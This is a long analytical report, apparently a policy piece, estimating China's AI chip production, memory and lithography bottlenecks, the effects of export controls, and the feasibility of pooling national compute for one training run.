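| Council on Foreign Relations, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4% |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | under 1 million without more foreign HBM | – |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | under 4% |

The Council on Foreign Relations multiplies assumed numbers of chips by their total processing performance, but does not work out where the memory would come from. Patel and colleagues estimate finished chips from the supply of dies and HBM. Epoch AI does both, but relies on SemiAnalysis for several of its inputs, so the close match for 2025 is not independent confirmation. The Council cites a SemiAnalysis forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate 805,000 for that year,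 and say CXMT's memory could support 250,000 to 300,000 in 2026.

Huawei probably made about 800,000 chips in 2025, a number the Council included only in its aggressive case. This makes little difference to the Council's conclusion. Even in the aggressive case, Huawei's compute falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia is growing too and its chips are improving faster.

None of these totals covers the whole Chinese industry. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei provides about 80% of China's domestic AI compute, so other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, would add roughly a quarter to Huawei's output. Nvidia also has American competitors, and the Council estimates that Google's AI chips alone added about a third to Nvidia's compute in 2025.

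The Institute for Progress's forecast implied a stock of about 9 million H100e at the end of 2027. That stock is built up over several years and includes smuggled and rented chips, so it can't be compared directly with Huawei's production in a single year.

### Forecasts that China will soon have enough

*Escape Velocity* (2026), an essay by the technology consultancy Futurum, predicts that US controls will stop constraining Chinese AI in about 2028. It cites the growth of Huawei's revenue from AI chips, from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and of CXMT's quarterly revenue, which rose about twentyfold in less than three years. Futurum expects CXMT to make HBM4 and SMIC to offer a better process by 2028.

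The revenue figure for Huawei is plausible. An earlier comparison by Epoch AI implies a price of about $26,000 for a 910C, so $4.73 billion in a quarter would equal sales of about 180,000 chips, or a little over 700,000 a year. But much of Huawei's growth came from TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory, which it can't obtain in the same way again. CXMT's revenue is a poor guide to how well it can make HBM, because most of it comes from ordinary DRAM. Futurum wrote in May 2026 that CXMT was shipping memory equivalent to HBM3E that year. But by October CXMT was preparing limited production, and most of its stacks did not work.

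Futurum also sets a lower standard than Epoch AI. It asks when China will have enough compute to do without American chips, and accepts that Huawei's chips will remain worse. China could have enough compute for most of its users long before it matched Nvidia. Epoch AI's forecast is a little better for Huawei when measured by memory speed, which matters more for inference, with the output of Ascends using Chinese HBM rising from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Futurum's date depends on HBM improving quickly, but progress has so far been slow.

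### What Huawei paid for and what the state provided

Huawei could have afforded the foreign parts without government help. Sophgo's order cost about $500 million, and at $15 per GB, all 13 million HBM stacks would have cost about $3 billion. Neither Epoch AI nor Patel and colleagues attribute these purchases to the Chinese government.

Huawei is also spending heavily on its own factories. According to Patel and colleagues, it bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion worth in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created to copy foreign machines, has raised $2.8 billion. Some of this money may come from subsidies or state investors, so these sums do not reliably measure what a company can do alone.

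The state's contribution is clearer in memory. China's national chip fund invested $2 billion in CXMT. In 2025 trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines. This suggests that Chinese officials, too, saw memory as the main bottleneck.

### Linking hundreds or thousands of chips

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in a single rack. Specifications collected by Epoch AI allow a rough comparison:

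| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia rack with 72 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (petaflops) | 289 | 162 |
| Total memory speed (terabytes a second) | 1,230 | 580 |
| Link speed per chip (terabytes a second) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Power for the AI chips alone (kilowatts) | 270 | 72 |

Huawei's system is faster in total but fills 16 racks and needs about twice as much power for the same amount of arithmetic. Its optical links and switches need additional power. Electricity is a smaller obstacle in China than in the United States, where Futurum says data centres in the main AI regions wait five to seven years for a grid connection. Jensen Huang has said that China has fully powered data centres standing empty. The extra chips are a bigger problem because China is short of HBM and can't easily spare five times as many packages for each system.

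The next version, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will link up to 8,192 chips. At 4-bit precision, it would match the arithmetic power of about 17 Nvidia racks with 72 B300s each. In both the CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's rack, every chip can communicate with every other at full speed. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't do this with 8,192 chips. The Atlas 950 connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the full system. Each chip can send one terabyte a second into the network, but data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested.

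The size of the slowdown depends on the model and the software. A mixture-of-experts model can spread its experts across many chips, so each chip stores fewer of them and has more free memory. Most messages between those chips are tiny, so the slower links matter less. A job that moves large amounts of data across the whole system would slow down more. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to tell how large the slowdown is.

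Nvidia's system has a similar weakness outside the rack, where each chip's connection slows from 900 to 100 gigabytes a second. Huawei's larger systems could therefore be better for some jobs that don't fit into one Nvidia rack. But they also have more components that can fail. Nvidia had manufacturing problems even with its 72-chip racks, and a SuperPoD has more than a hundred times as many chips.

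The Indian Express reports that Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, or fewer than three each on average. City News Service identifies them as 910C systems, but Huawei did not say how many chips they contained. If each had 384 chips, the average customer would have about 1,000 chips, far too few for a frontier training run.

Chip supply also limits the SuperPoDs. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would fill only 39 of them. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that, even in an aggressive case, Huawei could build about 600 SuperPoDs by the end of 2027, compared with almost 300,000 Nvidia racks. Huawei says its technology can connect a million processors, but that many would be two-thirds of the Ascends it makes in 2026.

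### Stacking logic dies

Huawei's long-term answer to its weaker chips is LogicFolding, which places one logic die on top of another. This fits more transistors into the same area without making them smaller. Signals can also take a short vertical path instead of a long one across the chip, which saves time and power. Huawei is trying the method first in its Kirin smartphone chips. It says partial stacking increased transistor density in the 2026 version by 54%. It also reports either 41% less power or a 13% higher clock speed, depending on how the chip runs.

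AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, but only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work with the same density of defects. If a factory bonded the dies without testing them first, about half of the two-layer phone chips would work, but only 1–2% of the large ones. Testing the dies before bonding would avoid much of this waste. Heat is another obstacle, because a phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts and an AI chip uses hundreds.

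Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia's Feynman chip, which should ship in 2028, will reportedly also use stacked dies, with smaller transistors made by a much more advanced process.

China is well placed to try. Its packaging companies have decades of experience, and the memory maker YMTC already bonds dies in a similar way. Export controls also don't cover most of the machines for joining two layers. At Besi, a leading maker of such machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Joining three or more layers would be harder, partly because the United States controls exports of the tools needed to fill vertical connections with metal.

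## SMIC and the state programme to replace foreign lithography

Huawei is turning to stacked chips because its foundry, SMIC, cannot print much smaller transistors. SMIC has deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines but no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) ones, because the Dutch government does not let ASML sell EUV machines to China. The Chinese government is paying to develop both kinds at home. Its engineers had an EUV prototype running by early 2025, but as of August 2026 there were no reports that it had produced a working chip.

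### How lithography prints a circuit

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the film. A chemical washes away the parts of the film that the light hit, and other machines etch into the uncovered areas or fill them with new material. A processor needs dozens of layers, and the finest must line up to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

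The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. So does the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the machine's optics can focus. In one exposure, repeating lines can't be closer together than:

minimum spacing = wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture)

The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The water raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, so the machines can print lines as little as about 71 nanometres apart. EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and, with a numerical aperture of 0.33, can print lines about 20 nanometres apart.

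Labels such as "7 nm" name generations of chips and don't measure anything on them. The closest wires in TSMC's 7 nm chips are about 40 nanometres apart, too close for a single DUV exposure. With multiple patterning, a factory can print every second wire, 80 nanometres apart, and then print the wires in between with a second exposure. If the second exposure is slightly off, some wires end up too close together and the chip may fail. bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML* notes that one exposure is enough for 28 nm-class chips, and that the extra exposures for 7 nm cause more alignment errors and leave fewer usable chips.

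EUV machines can often print such a layer in one exposure, but their light is very hard to produce and control. ASML's machines fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). The tin becomes a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius and gives off EUV light. Glass absorbs that light, so the machine focuses it with mirrors, which take the German company Zeiss months to make. Each machine costs about $250 million.

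### SMIC's chips without EUV

TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips by 2018 using only DUV machines, so SMIC was following a proven method. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, written in 2023, dates SMIC's first 7 nm chips to July 2022 at the latest. They were fairly simple processors for mining cryptocurrency. About a year later, SMIC was making a much more complicated chip for Huawei's Mate60 Pro phone.

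| SMIC process | Main use | Transistors per square millimetre |
|---|---|---|
| N+1 | Cryptocurrency mining chips, by July 2022 | – |
| N+2 | Mate60 Pro phone chip, August 2023 | – |
| N+3 | Kirin 9030 phone chip, Ascend 950 | 113 million |
| N+4 | Probably the Ascend 970, due in 2028 | 137 million |

The density figures come from Epoch AI, which considers N+3 and N+4 equivalent to a process between 5 nm and 7 nm. The TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chip fits 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, twice as many as N+3, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to stay about that far ahead through 2030. Lee reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (2026) that a teardown of the Kirin 9030 also found SMIC still had a large gap to close in energy efficiency.

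SMIC could make more advanced chips with DUV by adding exposures, but each one takes machine time and creates another chance of a defect. In 2023 CSIS wrote that no major international chipmaker had mass-produced 5 nm chips without EUV.

### What a working chip costs

If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies that work is:

yield = e^(–defects per square centimetre × die area)

Suppose a factory has 0.13 defects per square centimetre, and extra exposures double that to 0.26. The higher number is the one implied by Epoch AI's example of a phone chip with a 70% yield. CSIS assumes a price of $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer, which is what Apple paid TSMC. With that price, the cost of a working die is:

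| Die | Yield at 0.13 defects | Cost at 0.13 defects | Yield at 0.26 defects | Cost at 0.26 defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 137 mm² | 84% | $26 | 70% | $31 |
| Half of an Ascend 950, 400 mm² | 59% | $117 | 35% | $198 |
| Half of an Ascend 910C, 665 mm² | 42% | $295 | 18% | $702 |

Doubling the defects makes the phone chip only a fifth more expensive, but it more than doubles the cost of the largest die. The real difference would be greater, because extra exposures also raise the cost of processing each wafer.

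These costs are still small compared with the price of an AI chip. Huawei has been quoting about $37,000 for an Ascend 950DT, whose two main dies would cost about $400 in the worse case. A low yield does more harm by using up wafers than by raising costs. CSIS's industry sources put SMIC's 7 nm yield at roughly 50% in 2023, while TSMC had reached 76% in 2017.

SMIC planned to process 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. One large AI cluster of 100,000 Ascend 950s would need about 5,000 wafers, even at a yield of 35% and with a fifth of the finished packages failing. That is a seventh of a month's production if SMIC has reached its planned rate. China therefore doesn't need EUV to make the logic dies for a single cluster, though it would still need the memory.

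AI chips have to share SMIC's capacity with phone chips and other products. In 2023, analysts expected Huawei to sell 60 million phones in 2024. At CSIS's figure of 550 phone chips per wafer and a 50% yield, those phones would need about 18,000 wafers a month, half the planned capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, count 15 Chinese AI chip companies competing for SMIC's capacity.

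### What the state pays for

The Chinese government could support SMIC through years of losses on its most advanced chips, whereas a commercial foundry would eventually lose its investors. CSIS calculates that the government could buy all of SMIC's 7 nm production, at 35,000 wafers a month, for $4.2 billion a year. The third national chip fund, launched in May 2024 with $47.5 billion, could pay for 11 years of that production, or for 190 EUV machines if ASML were allowed to sell them.

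That fund followed others in 2014 and 2019. CSIS put total government support for the chip industry at more than $100 billion by 2023. In September 2023, Beijing also let chip companies deduct 120% of their research and development costs from their taxes.

SMIC as a whole is profitable and does not need a bailout. It made $428 million on revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with its factories running at 97.3% of capacity, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. These figures include many older chips, so they don't show whether its 7 nm production is profitable. But SMIC is China's only foundry at that level, and James (2026) argues in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that US sanctions have given it a captive market. SMIC can therefore charge customers for the wafers it wastes, so the government does not have to cover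 the whole cost.

The government also coordinates the companies. In March 2023 it reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and the toolmakers AMEC and Naura at the centre of a new self-reliance programme, with Huawei effectively in charge. Reuters' sources describe a similar arrangement for EUV, in which the state runs the project and Huawei coordinates companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers. They say Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs the country's leaders.

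### The EUV prototype

The prototype EUV machine is in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen and fills nearly a whole factory floor. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that it was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip. Eight months later, James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, still described it as a prototype that had produced no chips.

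The prototype's main weakness is its optics. The Changchun Institute of Optics, a state research institute, made the prototype operational by getting EUV light into its optical system. But the researchers have struggled to obtain mirrors like Zeiss's, and their own optics still need much work. They have taken other parts from old ASML machines and bought some second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer. Reuters' sources say the prototype also contains restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon.

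In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed a separate EUV light source at an industrial fair. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, calls the company Langdao Silex. A Russian news item, *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), calls it Landau Flint and reports its claims of more than 15 watts of EUV light and more than 100 hours of continuous operation. Commercial machines need hundreds of watts. All else being equal, a wafer that takes one minute to expose with a 300-watt source would take 20 minutes with a 15-watt source. The start-up says 90% of the components are Chinese and expects series production in three to five years. SMIC's investment arm is one of its backers.

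South Korean experts were sceptical. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told Jo that such announcements may be meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. He said China had claimed to have a DUV machine a few years earlier, but he had not heard of anyone using it in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. The start-up is also raising money, which gives it a reason to sound optimistic.

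### Parts and experience

The state can hire experts more easily than it can replace ASML's suppliers. In 2019 China began offering chip specialists working abroad help buying a home and signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. The recruits for the EUV project included recently retired ASML engineers, who worked under false names. Lin Nan, who used to run ASML's light-source technology, now leads a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against another former engineer, who was accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and still works in Beijing with Chinese government support, according to court documents.

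These engineers know how the machine works, but they don't have Zeiss's factory. A team of about 100 recent graduates takes apart and reassembles components of DUV and EUV machines while a camera films each desk. This can teach them how a part fits together, but it is much less useful for learning how its maker polished a mirror or kept quality consistent across hundreds of copies.

DUV shows how long it can take to turn a prototype into a dependable product. China has begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines, the type with water under the lens, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report. The maker, Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in capital, planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML expected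 to ship about 130 in 2026 and, according to bin.ua, plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027.

Aishengna's machines still need testing, and some critical parts come from Japan. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase wrote that a handful of machines does not show that China can build machines fit for mass production, which have to stay fast, accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers. Toolmakers find many faults only after customers start using their machines every day. Aishengna can start finding these faults by sending its first machines to SMIC and other chipmakers.

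China has made more progress with simpler equipment. Dry lithography machines have no water layer and print coarser patterns. SMEE, a Shanghai company, says its dry machines have processed more than 10 million wafers (Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*). James reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, although KLA mainly makes inspection equipment.

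### Gaps in the equipment controls

SMIC built its 7 nm production line largely with machines it could buy legally. When the United States blacklisted the company in December 2020, export licences faced a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below. Almost no machine fits that description, because a factory can use most of the same equipment for 14 nm and 7 nm chips. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the US government approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers. Some American companies also made equipment in Singapore or Malaysia that the rules didn't cover.

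The October 2022 controls were much broader, but allied governments took longer to act. Japan's restrictions took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, with some deliveries allowed until the end of that year. China imported $5.0 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from Japan and the Netherlands, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

The 2022 rules also depend partly on what the seller knows. A company may still sell many kinds of tools for making older chips, so a buyer can claim that it will make 28 nm chips and then use the tools to make 7 nm chips. SemiAnalysis accused SMIC of doing this. CSIS's sources disagreed about whether complete machines were being diverted, but several said SMIC used shell companies to get parts. Two said South Korean firms were providing parts and maintenance for American equipment.

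Restricting servicing is probably the strongest option left for limiting SMIC's chip production. SMIC already owns the DUV machines it uses to make 7 nm chips, so a ban on new sales would not stop that production. But the machines wear out and need spare parts and specialist repairs. The MATCH Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026, would bar ASML from supplying or servicing immersion DUV machines at SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese chipmakers. Congress was still considering it in July. ASML would lose money, since China accounted for about 16% of its sales in the first half of 2026.

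Cutting off service would also give those chipmakers a reason to accept Aishengna's machines before they are as good as ASML's. Twenty-five machines could keep a small part of the most important production going, but they would not replace the ones SMIC and the others have.

### Huawei's recovery and Fujian Jinhua's failure

The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019 and cut off its supply of foreign-made chips in two further steps, in May and August 2020. The gaps between these steps gave Huawei time to build a huge stockpile, but the controls still hurt the company badly. Its revenue fell by 28.5% in 2021, and early in 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, compared with 240 million in 2019.

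Huawei returned to the 5G phone market in August 2023 with the Mate60 Pro. Its own engineers designed the phone's main chip, probably with pirated American software. SMIC made the chip with foreign machines, using the N+2 process it had been working on since at least early 2020. The recovery took three years from the final cut-off and depended heavily on skills and equipment that the two companies already had.

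In October 2018, the US added Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company set up to make DRAM, to its Entity List. The company was still preparing for mass production and relied on American machines and technology from a Taiwanese partner, UMC. The American toolmakers withdrew their engineers and UMC suspended its work, leaving the factory without the help it needed to start production.

The flash memory maker YMTC falls between the two. It began preparing for American controls in 2019, with more than 800 employees working full-time to remove American technology from its supply chain. When the US blacklisted it in December 2022, it had to abandon plans for its most advanced product, but by 2023 it was reportedly confident enough to restart advanced production.

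All three companies had government support, so money doesn't explain why they did so differently. Huawei and YMTC had working products, experienced engineers and time to prepare, while Fujian Jinhua had none of these. But the controls did not stop Fujian Jinhua permanently, and Epoch AI lists it among the Chinese companies likely to have meaningful capacity for high-bandwidth memory by 2030.

### When China could have its own EUV machines

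The available estimates refer to different milestones:

| Milestone | Date | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2028 | Chinese government target |
| Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2030 | People close to the project |
| Series production of the start-up's light source | 2029–2031 | The start-up |
| Advanced Chinese lithography machines | Probably after 2030 | Epoch AI |
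| Commercial Chinese immersion DUV | Mid-2030s | AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cited by bin.ua |
| Viable Chinese EUV machine | Unlikely before 2036 | Experts interviewed by Jo |

The best argument for an early date is that China is copying a machine that already works. ASML had to find out whether EUV lithography was possible, and some of the ideas it tested failed. Jeff Koch, an analyst at SemiAnalysis who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that China's machine was "technically feasible" and only the timeline was in doubt. China also has former ASML employees and real components to study. And because the government doesn't need to make a profit, it could use a machine far too slow for TSMC to buy.

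ASML's own history suggests a later date. It took 18 years to go from its first EUV prototype in 2001 to its customers' first sales of chips made with the technology in 2019. At that pace, China would reach the same point in 2043. China should be faster, since it has an example to follow and a working chip is an easier goal than a commercial one, but a target of 2030 allows only five years from first light. Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV equipment, but gave no date (*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026)).

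A working chip by about 2030 is possible, but SMIC probably won't have machines it can rely on for mass production until well into the 2030s. In the AI Futures Project's forecast, China takes about another decade to commercialise even the older immersion technology, which is much easier than EUV. A secret programme could be further along than outsiders know, but the light source shown in October suggests that at least one Chinese team is still far from the power it needs.

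Meanwhile, TSMC plans to start making 1.6 nm-class chips by 2028 and 1.4 nm-class chips by 2029. If SMIC got its first usable EUV machine in 2030, it could begin learning to make the kind of 5 nm chips that TSMC first mass-produced with EUV in 2020.

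## Pooling the country's chips for one training run

SMIC will probably lack EUV machines for years, but China already has a large stock of AI chips, spread among many companies and data centres. Unlike a company, the government could order the owners to hand over their chips, or time on them, and use them all to train a single model. This is still only a proposal, and there is no public evidence that China has attempted it.

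### China's total stock

ChinaTalk estimated the stock by adding up every way in which Chinese companies get chips. The total comes to 2.8 million H100e at about the end of 2025:

| Source of chips | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
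| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Rented chips are the largest and least certain item. ChinaTalk simulated their number from known overseas projects and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. The most important known project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk also asked the four big American cloud providers how much of their capacity serves Chinese companies, but none would say. The Institute for Progress estimated a similar number of rented chips, 1 million H100e, but for a year later.

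A companion article by ChinaTalk starts from the work that the chips do. It estimates that chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other services need 237,000 H100e running around the clock. If deployed inference chips are busy 55% of the time, China needs about 431,000 H100e for them, and the training cluster brings the minimum to 558,000. ChinaTalk then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are at work at any moment:

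558,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The match between the two results depends heavily on the 20% figure. Using 10% would give 5.6 million, and using 30% would give 1.9 million. The last step also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes inference chips that are waiting for work. Only about 270,000 chips are busy at any moment, including an average of 34,000 H100e for training. Dividing that total by 20% gives 1.4 million.

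Epoch AI's figures imply that the chips inside China totaled about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, since *Geopolitics of AI* describes the smuggled chips as roughly a third of China's compute. ChinaTalk's total is close to that, at 1.8 million without rented chips, though ChinaTalk took many of its numbers for Nvidia and Huawei chips from Epoch AI.

The Chinese government also publishes a total. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) gives 2,185 exaflops for June 2026, up 177% in a year. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. The newspaper doesn't mention the precision, but the increase fits the 788 exaflops for June 2025 that Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports for 16-bit numbers. At 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second for each H100, China had:

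2,185 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 million H100e

The official count is close to the other estimates, but the growth it implies is hard to explain. China would have added 1.4 million H100e in twelve months, more than Epoch AI's estimates imply for the whole Chinese chip industry in 2026. The count may include smuggled chips or data centres not yet running.

CSIS projected that five American AI developers would have 2.21 million H100s at the end of 2024. By the official count, China as a whole reached that level about 18 months later.

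### What single companies have

There is no reliable public list of what each Chinese company owns. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which breaks down the holdings of the big American companies, puts all Chinese owners in one category and leaves out smuggled chips. The clusters and holdings with published figures are small beside the national total:

| Owner | Chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
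| Huawei (Horinger) | Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | Operating |
| DeepSeek (Inner Mongolia) | 160,000 Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Planned |
| DeepSeek | About 50,000 Nvidia chips | 25,000 | Outside estimate, early 2025 |
| Meituan | 50,000 Chinese accelerators | 17,000–19,000 | Company's claim |

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent probably each own more chips than DeepSeek, but those chips also have to run shopping sites, video apps and cloud services. DeepSeek's planned cluster would be among the largest known groups of Huawei chips, according to TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg. DeepSeek intends to use it for inference and has no current plans to train models on it.

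The largest American sites are much larger. Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, so Colossus 2 must have about 1.2 million H100e. That is well over half of the total that Epoch AI's figures imply for all of China at the end of 2025.

### How many chips a national run would need

At 35% utilisation for 100 days, one H100 performs about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. A Chinese run of that size would need:

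5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²¹) ≈ 170,000 H100e

| Training run | H100e for 100 days | Share of 2.8 million | Share of the 1.8 million in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as Grok 4's | 170,000 | 6% | 9% |
| Ten times larger | 1.7 million | 60% | about 90% |

China could match Grok 4's training run without a national effort. Huawei's Horinger site alone would need just under seven months at 35% utilisation, or more than a year if slow links halved utilisation. Huawei would have to stop all its other work there, but it wouldn't need anyone else's chips.

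Pooling would matter for a training run ten times the size of Grok 4's. If training compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, frontier runs will reach that size in early 2027, about 20 months after Grok 4. Nobody outside the companies knows whether compute is still growing at that rate, because there are no reliable estimates of how much was used to train the closed models of 2026.

### Why the usable pool is smaller

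China's total compute includes chips that can't easily work together and some that Beijing doesn't control, so the country would struggle to use all of it for one training run. Jensen Huang thinks China already has enough compute for frontier AI. "AI is a parallel computing problem, isn't it?" he asked in a podcast interview quoted in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, and wondered why China couldn't use four or ten times as many chips. He is right that many weak chips can share the work of a few strong ones, as they did in the TaihuLight supercomputer.

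The first chips to exclude from the pool are the million H100e abroad. Beijing can't requisition a cluster in Malaysia, and the cluster's operator now needs an American licence to serve a large Chinese tenant.

China has a mixture of chips, including Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910B. In a normal training run, every chip processes its share of the data, and all of them combine their results before the next step begins. The 910B is about a third as fast as the H100, so if both get equal shares, the H100 spends about two-thirds of its time waiting. Engineers can give the slower chip less work, but they would still have to get Nvidia's and Huawei's software to exchange data quickly and round numbers in compatible ways.

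A planner would therefore probably build the run around one family of chips. ChinaTalk's figures give these pools:

| Pool | H100e | Main drawback for a large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, A800 and H800 | 217,000 | Older; many are a third as fast as an H100 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 452,000 | Scattered among many buyers |
| Nvidia H20 | 224,000 | About 1.5 million slow chips, better for inference |
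| Huawei Ascend 910C | 499,000 | Software; little record in very large runs |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 202,000 | Slower than the 910C |
| Other Chinese chips | 204,000 | At least nine makers, each with its own hardware |

Epoch AI notes that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of computing power in China, but only by peak speed and without counting smuggled chips. The best pool for training is still the chips in the first two rows, equivalent to about 670,000 H100s. If they could all work together at 35% utilisation, they would match the compute used to train Grok 4 in 25 days and finish a run ten times larger in about 250 days.

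Developing a model also takes compute beyond the single run, which Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated uses a fifth of a programme's total. If they are right, the same pool would need about four months for a whole programme at Grok 4's scale and almost three and a half years for one ten times larger. By then the model would be badly out of date. The government could save some of that time by using companies' past experiments, if the companies shared them.

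China's AI companies already use these chips to train their own models. ChinaTalk's demand-side article estimates that all training in the country takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. It based this estimate on the compute DeepSeek reported for its V3 run, adding 50% in case DeepSeek had understated it. The ten-times run would take about 4 billion H100e-hours. To supply them, the government would have to stop other developers' training and take over chips that serve users.

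ChinaTalk's 20% figure suggests that most of China's chips are idle, but much of this slack is temporary because the figure includes chips in transit, in newly built clusters and between training runs. Pooling chips for one training run might therefore affect users more than the figure implies. Demand is also rising. In one of ChinaTalk's scenarios, AI use in China grows fivefold in 2026 and inference alone needs about 2.2 million H100e, as many as the official count for the whole country in June.

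Other idle chips would be the easiest for Beijing to take but the hardest to use because they are scattered across low-quality data centres. During the boom, companies and local governments with little technical experience bought chips because they expected ownership alone to be profitable, according to ChinaTalk's account of China's chip surplus. China added at least a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000, but developers were short of good clusters of 10,000.

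### Training across several sites

The government could move scattered chips into a few large data centres, but this would mean months of lost work and some breakages. It could instead leave the chips where they are and connect the sites.

The heaviest data traffic in a training run can't travel between cities. By DeepSeek's calculation for V4-Pro's expert layers, a site with 50,000 H100s at 35% utilisation would need a combined link speed of 2.8 million gigabytes a second. Data centres achieve this with short cables between tens of thousands of pairs of chips, and no long-distance line is nearly that fast.

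Each site therefore has to hold a complete copy of the model and train it on different data. The sites exchange only the changes they have made to the parameters. At two bytes for each of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters, an exchange is 3.2 terabytes, which takes 64 seconds over a line that carries 50 gigabytes a second. If a training step takes 20 seconds and the sites make an exchange after every step, the chips spend about three-quarters of their time waiting.

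The data centres can also exchange updates less often. If they do so every 100 steps, or 2,000 seconds of work, a 64-second exchange takes up only 3% of the time. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them may produce a model that has learned less from the same data than a single model would have. CSIS writes that China is reportedly already training models in distributed data centres, but that doing so well would require breakthroughs in methods that don't keep every chip synchronised.

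Distance matters much less. China Daily puts the network delay between Inner Mongolia and Beijing at no more than 5 milliseconds, which is negligible when an exchange takes a minute. ChinaTalk says delays probably prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips abroad for large training runs. This could be true of a run split between China and Malaysia, but a company can do the whole run in Malaysia.

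Connecting sites works best when they are few, large and similar in size. A site with 1,000 chips has to send and receive the same 3.2 terabytes as a site with 50,000, but does only a fiftieth of the work. So China might join Horinger to two or three other big data centres, but it would gain little from adding hundreds of small municipal ones.

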